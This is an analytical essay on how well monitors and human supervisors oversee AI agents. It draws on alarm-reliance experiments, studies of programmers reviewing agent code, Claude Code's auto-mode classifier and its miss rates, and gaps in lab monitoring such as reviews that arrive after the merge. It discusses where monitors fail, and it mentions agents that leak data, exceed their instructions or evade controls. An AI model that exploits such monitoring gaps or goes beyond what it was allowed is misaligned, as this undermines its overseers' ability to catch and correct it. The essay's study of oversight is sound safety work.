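Reviewing models may also rely too readily on the output of other tools. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in 916 pairs of functions, each with a flawed and a repaired version. They supplied notes that appeared to come from an automatic code analyser. Some notes were true, while others falsely described a missing safety check as present, or a check added in the repair as missing.

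False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. A model given a false alarm has something specific to look for and finds the check when it looks, but an assurance gives it no reason to look. In this respect the models resembled people who are cautious about acting on alarms but rely freely on silence.

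Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having a model verify each of the analyser's claims separately, and then showing it which ones were false, improved accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model. For a second model the gain was smaller and could have been chance. The results cover only short pieces of C and C++ code, but they suggest that in layered monitoring, a model reviewing the random 5% should not be told that the probes found nothing. It might take that as evidence that the transcript is harmless, and so tend to miss whatever the probes had missed.

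### Which tests carry over from ordinary alarms

Of the tests used on other devices, those that check whether a monitor is running carry over best to learned monitors. A learned monitor can send regular messages to show that it is running, and its owner can count what it reviews. The owner can also run a proof test of the whole chain by planting a transcript of obvious misconduct in live traffic, without warning the responders, and timing how long someone takes to react. This would reveal a disconnected stage or an alert that nobody receives, much as pushing an airliner's throttles forward at the gate checks its takeoff warning.

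The schedule for such tests has to change, however, because a probe's weights, unlike a relay, do not wear out with time. The probe's accuracy falls when the monitored model, the instructions or the work changes, which may happen twice in a week and then not for months. Developers should therefore test accuracy after every significant change rather than monthly or yearly. Programs can still crash and connections can fail at any time, so developers also need to check regularly that the monitor is working.

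Seeded tests of accuracy only partly work for learned AI monitors. The 3/n rule still applies, and the cases still need to be varied, but planted transcripts, unlike pictures of guns in luggage, become outdated. According to OpenAI, test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. The company now gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, changing their approach as they go. It can then check whether its safeguards catch what the agents find. This produces more varied tests than a fixed set, but safeguards that pass them could still miss misbehavior the agents didn't find.

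It is also harder to make a second monitor independent of the first when both are learned. Two smoke detectors may share a power supply, but two learned monitors may also have learned the same mistakes. Developers often build their AI monitors from their own internal models, which may share training data and blind spots with each other and with the model they watch. A probe and a model that reads reasoning use different evidence, so they may fail in different ways, though this also has to be tested.

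The failure rate is the hardest figure to carry over from relays to learned monitors. The owner of one relay can use records from thousands of others, but a learned monitor and the model it watches may both be new, and few outsiders can examine either. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed the problem in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). According to ExecutiveGov, the review found no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools, few ways for organisations to share information about incidents, and difficulty in detecting when performance gets worse over time. A company would therefore have almost no way to learn from others how often monitors like its own fail.

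The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report from the institute, warns that AI systems may become harder to monitor as they develop. Anyone who quotes a hit rate for a learned monitor should therefore give the date, the version of the monitored model and the kinds of misconduct tested, because the figure may not hold for others.

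## Whether people's reliance follows the monitor's real reliability

Even an accurate estimate of a monitor's hit rate is useful only if it affects how often the supervisor checks. People's reliance looks like judgement, as Moray's defenders would expect, if they check a poor monitor often and a good one rarely, but it looks like a lapse if they rarely check either. Psychologists have studied this with simple alarms for decades. Studies of people who supervise AI agents are newer, and few measure reliance as directly.

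### Alarms that people could check

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 students in Berlin ran a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic, while containers of the finished product passed a control station. An alarm system showed a red light if it classified a container as faulty and a green light if not. The light was red for 80% of the faulty containers but also for 40% of the good ones.

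These rates stayed the same throughout, but the experimenters varied how many containers were faulty, so between 10% and 90% of the red lights were correct, depending on the group. The share of green lights that were correct fell from 98% in the group with the fewest faulty containers to 41% in the group with the most.

The students knew how reliable their alarm was. Each first practised on 100 containers, and a buzzer sounded after every wrong decision. They then estimated the alarm's reliability, and the experimenters showed them the true figures.

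In the second experiment, 80 students could check any container before deciding what to do with it. A check always gave the right answer but took about eight seconds, during which the student could not order chemicals. The students checked almost none of the green lights when 98% were correct and about 40% when 93% were correct, and they checked more as the green lights became less reliable. Their reliance therefore followed the alarm's reliability closely.

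Judged by the points on offer, the students even checked too much, which makes them sceptical in Moray's terms. A correct decision about a container earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2, so a check that prevented a mistake was worth 4 points. In the first experiment, where no checks were possible, students typically filled an order about every ten seconds and earned 1.5 points for each. In the eight seconds a check took, they could therefore have earned about 1.2 points, so checking was worthwhile only if their best guess had at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Even if they gave up only half that many points by checking, the threshold would be about 15%. A green light that was right 93% of the time had a 7% chance of being wrong, which is below both thresholds.

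The students were even more sceptical about red lights. When 90% of the red lights were false, the students checked nearly all of them. When 90% were correct, their most common response was to act on the light without checking. Ignoring every red light in the first group would have been wrong one time in ten, as would acting on every red light in the second. The students accepted this risk if it meant reworking a good container but not if it meant passing a bad one, although both mistakes carried the same penalty. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made passing a bad container seem worse.

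In the third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, and students checked only slightly less often. In the fourth, a check took eight seconds again, but students had an extra task, which reduced checking much more. They checked only about 9% of the green lights that were 93% reliable. In the group with 90% false alarms, three of the 12 students ignored nearly every red light.

Competing work also made people miss most of the automation's failures in the 1993 flight-simulation experiment. But the students in Berlin had been checking these green lights too much, so competing work brought their checking closer to the best rate. A drop in checking under a heavy workload therefore doesn't by itself show inattention.

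### When checking was impossible

In the first experiment, 56 students had to decide without any way of checking. In three of the groups, at most half of the red lights were correct. Of the 35 students in these groups, 16 ignored at least 90% of the red lights, an example of the "cry-wolf" effect. Under the experiment's scoring, ignoring the alarms was sensible for anyone whose alarms were mostly false.

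Another 16 acted on some red lights and ignored others. This is harder to defend, and it shows that people can know an alarm's reliability without using that knowledge well. In the group whose red lights were correct 30% of the time, these students acted on 47% of them on average. Choosing at random at that rate is right about 51% of the time, whereas ignoring every red light is right 70% of the time.

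Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, tested whether trust explained how often people acted on alarms. How often participants acted on red lights correlated at 0.65 with how reliable they thought those lights were, and at 0.35 with how much they said they trusted them. Trust did not account for the link between perceived reliability and behaviour. The 56 participants are almost certainly the same people as in the first experiment, because the two groups match in sex and mean age.

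Wiczorek and Manzey think the participants weighed what they could gain by acting on a red light against the orders they would lose. This fits the results, but the payoffs were the same for everyone, so the experiment could not test this explanation directly. The trust question may not have measured trust well. Participants reported the least trust in the red lights when half were correct, and more when nearly all were false, so their answers may have reflected how predictable the lights were.

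### Why misses and false alarms have different effects

False alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance, because only a miss shows that silence can be wrong. The first Berlin experiment supports this. In the three groups whose green lights were right at least 86% of the time, every student left nearly all green-lit containers alone, although between 50% and 90% of their red lights were false. But Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Dixon and colleagues in which false alarms also reduced reliance, perhaps because people who see false alarms start to expect misses too.

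People also discover the two errors in different ways. An alarm draws the supervisor's attention, so if they look and find nothing, they learn that it was false, but only someone who is already looking will notice a miss.

### Looking less at a better alarm

Onnasch and colleagues studied reliance by itself, using an alarm that missed faults but never gave a false alarm. Their 65 engineering students steered a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and watched four engine gauges, which showed 16 faults in each of three ten-minute blocks. A control group had no alarm. The experimenters told the other students only that their alarm was not perfectly reliable. A fault disappeared after ten seconds if nobody responded, and the students got no notice that they had missed it.

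The table shows the alarm's hit rate, how reliable the students thought it was, and what they caught. The third column comes from an earlier report of the same experiment, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey's *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (2012).

| Alarm's hit rate | Students' average estimate | Alarm's misses that students caught | All faults caught by student or alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
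| No alarm | – | – | 73% |
| 68.75% | 67% | 75% | 91% |
| 75% | 72% | 71% | 92% |
| 87.5% | 80% | 58% | 93% |
| 93.75% | 87% | 51% | 96% |

Eye-tracking showed that students with the two best alarms spent the least time looking at the gauges. Students with the worst alarm looked at them more and more as the session went on, about as much as those with no alarm. These differences appeared while the alarm was silent, as expected if misses affect reliance.

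Researchers have called results like those in the third column complacency. Students seem to have caught fewer of the misses when the alarm was better, although the differences could be due to chance. (The best alarm missed only one fault per block, so the 51% figure is based on 39 misses.) But students looked less because the better alarms left them fewer faults to find, and the last column shows no sign that these alarms made the whole system less safe.

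Alarms for serious hazards are usually much more reliable than this. Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo in which the automation was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. The more reliable it was, the fewer of its failures people caught and the longer they took to catch them. They did not improve over three sessions of about 100 minutes each. It is unclear whether they were wrong to check so little, since at 99.7% reliability any given check will probably find nothing.

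### The 70% estimate

An alarm may stop being useful if it is too unreliable. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 22 studies. According to Onnasch and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon found that people and automation together did better the more reliable the automation was, and that below a reliability of about 70%, people did worse with it than without it. The 95% confidence interval for this threshold runs from 65% to 75%.

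One group of students had an alarm that caught 68.75% of faults, just below the threshold. Together with the alarm, they still caught far more faults than the control group. But the alarm did not free them to look elsewhere. Their steering was the best of any group at the start but no better than the others' by the end.

The 70% figure comes from laboratory tasks in which something goes wrong about every minute, so it may not apply to monitors for rare hazards. Reliability above 70% also doesn't ensure that people supervise the machine well. In 1993, May and colleagues looked for a level of reliability at which complacency disappeared and did not find one. The two results are compatible because an aid can improve the combined performance of person and machine even if the person misses more of the machine's failures than they would if watching alone.

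### If misses never come to light

The Berlin students got feedback from a buzzer and a table of true figures. The students in the engine experiment had no such feedback, but they could still discover a miss if they looked at the gauges in time. A supervisor who learns about misses only this way has a biased sample, because it leaves out the misses they didn't spot in time.

Suppose a monitor has a hit rate of h, and the supervisor notices a share q of its misses. Of the hazards the supervisor knows about, the monitor caught

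h / (h + q(1 − h)).

If a monitor catches 70% of hazards and the supervisor notices three-quarters of the misses, the monitor will appear to catch about 76%. If the supervisor notices only a tenth of the misses, it will appear to catch about 96%, and if they notice none, 100%, however bad the monitor is. A supervisor who starts to check less will therefore see the monitor's apparent record improve, which seems to justify checking even less.

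The students in the engine experiment did not show this bias. The formula predicts that those with the best alarm would estimate its reliability at about 97%, but they estimated it at 87%. They knew from the start that the alarm was imperfect, and half an hour may have been too short for the bias to develop.

In real work, people often discover a missed fault eventually, for example when an overheated engine fails. But if the hazard is rare, this may be the first miss the supervisor learns about. Nothing in the Berlin results suggests that people could adjust their checking to a reliability they can't observe.

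### Programmers who check an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when an AI agent's mistakes trigger no warning. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, several of whom said they didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong. In the experiment, 36 people who could program in Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks.

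Automated tests checked the agent's code before the participant could hand it in. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct and passed. In two, it had an obvious defect and failed, with a comment that explained the problem. In the other two, it had a defect that the tests did not cover, so it passed. Half of the code that passed was therefore defective. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

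Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found it. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, such as running an example or asking the agent to check its work. They produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases, and they misread it in five of those. In one task, the agent's code totalled a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task did not reveal the error. To find it, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have given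 a total of zero.

A measure of how often people check would therefore have missed the problem, because many of these checks could not have found the fault.

Between the two rounds of three tasks, the experimenters showed participants how their first solutions had done. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks were relevant, and they interpreted the results better. Their average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Feedback may therefore improve people's checking without making them less confident, which would fit the Berlin finding about trust. But every participant got feedback, so practice could account for some or all of the improvement.

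An obvious failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. If it holds up, a single correct task was enough to restore people's reliance, which is far too little evidence to justify relying again.

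### Approving what an agent asks to do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In "auto mode", a classifier decides which actions may go ahead instead of the user. By August 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests.

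A 97% approval rate is, on its own, little evidence of whether people read the requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Testing whether people read the requests requires including one they should refuse.

In an Anthropic study reported by the software vendor Hyrax, 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) blocked a dangerous command. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

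A permission request works like an alarm that is nearly always false, and approving it without reading is an example of the cry-wolf effect. The Berlin students checked almost every alarm even when 90% were false. They may have behaved differently from the testers because they had just learned from a buzzer which of their decisions were wrong, and because far more than 90% of permission requests are probably harmless. The testers may also have had little to lose if a command did damage, so programmers working on their own files might be more careful.

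Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. This is plausible, but users can also reject a plan because they wanted something else, so the 39% rejection rate does not measure how well they spot danger.

The classifier's miss rate depends on the test. It missed 11% of the commands in the experiment with testers. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that in earlier tests it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 actions that went beyond an agent's instructions. With only 52 cases, the true rate for such actions could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product.

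On these figures, also asking people to approve every command would add little. If a person blocks 13.6% of what the classifier misses, the overall miss rate falls only from 11% to about 9.5%. But in auto mode, a supervisor who used to answer approval requests now has to trust that the commands the classifier doesn't flag are safe, and may never learn how often it is wrong.

### Experienced users

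If people learn how far they can rely on an agent, experienced users should supervise it differently from beginners. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), a reprint of an Anthropic study, compares the two groups using Claude Code usage data. Beginners, with about ten sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without asking for approval. Anthropic attributes both differences to experienced users no longer approving each action and instead stepping in when something needs their attention.

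That would be close to eutactic behaviour, but the data cannot confirm it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more cautious about the same figures, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". It adds that they may set more ambitious tasks and that the product kept improving. People who disliked the agent may have stopped using it, which would make the remaining experienced users a different group. Above all, the figures count interruptions but don't show whether people interrupted when the agent was going wrong.

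### Reviews that arrive after the merge

Organisations can also rely too much on a quiet monitor. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, analysed how AI companies supervise their coding agents. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, they described a typical company based on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published, and applied to it three methods that engineers use to find hazards in aircraft, nuclear power stations and chemical plants.

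At Anthropic and OpenAI, the monitors reviewed an agent's session after it had ended. OpenAI said that its monitor had a delay of about 30 minutes and covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, although outside reviewers later found gaps in this coverage, as described earlier. A colleague might therefore have approved the agent's code and merged it into the company's main program before a warning arrived. A reviewer who took the lack of a warning as reassurance during that time would have been relying on a check that the monitor had not finished.

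The agent sends human reviewers its own explanation along with its code. The researchers warn that people who read the explanation first tend to accept it, which makes their review less independent.

They also describe how supervision can weaken through decisions that each seem sensible. Staff drop monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real, exceptions to permissions accumulate, and review requirements stay the same as the amount of code grows. Dropping a rule may be reasonable if it keeps producing false alarms. But removing a rule that never flags anything saves reviewers no time, and a rule that guards against a rare disaster could have the same record.

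Monitors can also become inadequate when a company brings in a new model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) therefore requires safeguards to match the deployed model's abilities at all times. If the model's abilities exceed what the safeguards can handle, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

The Oxford and SaferAI analysis identifies ways supervision could fail but does not measure how often it does. Help Net Security notes that the analysis relies on public descriptions of how things are supposed to work. One of its methods also assumes that problems come from people doing their best under pressure, which would not hold for an agent trying to evade its controls.

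### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They take Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use and apply it to people who leave work to agents and then have to catch the agents' mistakes. If they are right, even people whose reliance matches an agent's reliability today may later become unable to judge that reliability.

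The argument assumes that supervision takes skill, and some direct evidence supports this. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. This pattern fits the assumption, although the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

The evidence that using AI reduces skill is more mixed. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that report weaker critical thinking and less vigilance among people who rely on automated systems. They also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions, but this does not show that people would fail to spot a fault in a program. Some of the evidence is self-reported. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that their coding skills were "getting rusty".

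The claim that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them is an inference from these findings. In the coding experiment, participants who often delegated work to agents resolved silent defects about as well as those who seldom delegated. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because an experiment with 36 people in a single session could easily have missed a gradual decline. A proper test would follow the same programmers for months or years, vary how much they delegate, and regularly give them defects to find. I think the argument is plausible enough to justify such a test, but not yet strong enough to settle how companies should organise their work.

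### Which remedies have been tested

Giving people access to the raw data has some of the best experimental support. In the Berlin experiments, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared once students could check alarms themselves, and it partly returned when they had more work to do. An employer who wants people to check alarms therefore has to give them time as well as access. Manzey and colleagues report that when checking is impossible, alarms that show how likely a hazard is can help people make better decisions than a simple red or green light.

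In the study of AI auditors described earlier, about 40% of flags were correct. The Berlin students checked most alarms when the alarms were about this reliable, even with the extra task, so reviewers might tolerate such a rate if they could check each flag quickly. They may not tolerate the flags if misconduct is rarer in practice and nearly all flags are false.

The most promising remedy for missed faults is to let people see the automation fail. Bahner and colleagues found that people who had seen their aid make mistakes in training checked it more. The coding experiment suggests that the effect of one failure may wear off quickly, so a single demonstration during training may not be enough.

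Anthropic has tested replacing people's approvals with a classifier, which blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did, but it is unclear who will notice what the classifier misses. Two other papers propose changes without testing them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses in an agent's work, rotating the people who supervise it, and training them to recognise fatigue. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that coding tools should point out which requirements the tests have not covered.

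Companies could also run Anthropic's experiment regularly, much as airports test their luggage screeners. A coding tool could occasionally show programmers a harmless imitation of a dangerous command and then tell them it was a test. Programmers would learn how often they miss such commands, and employers could see whether the feedback keeps programmers attentive after fifty requests.
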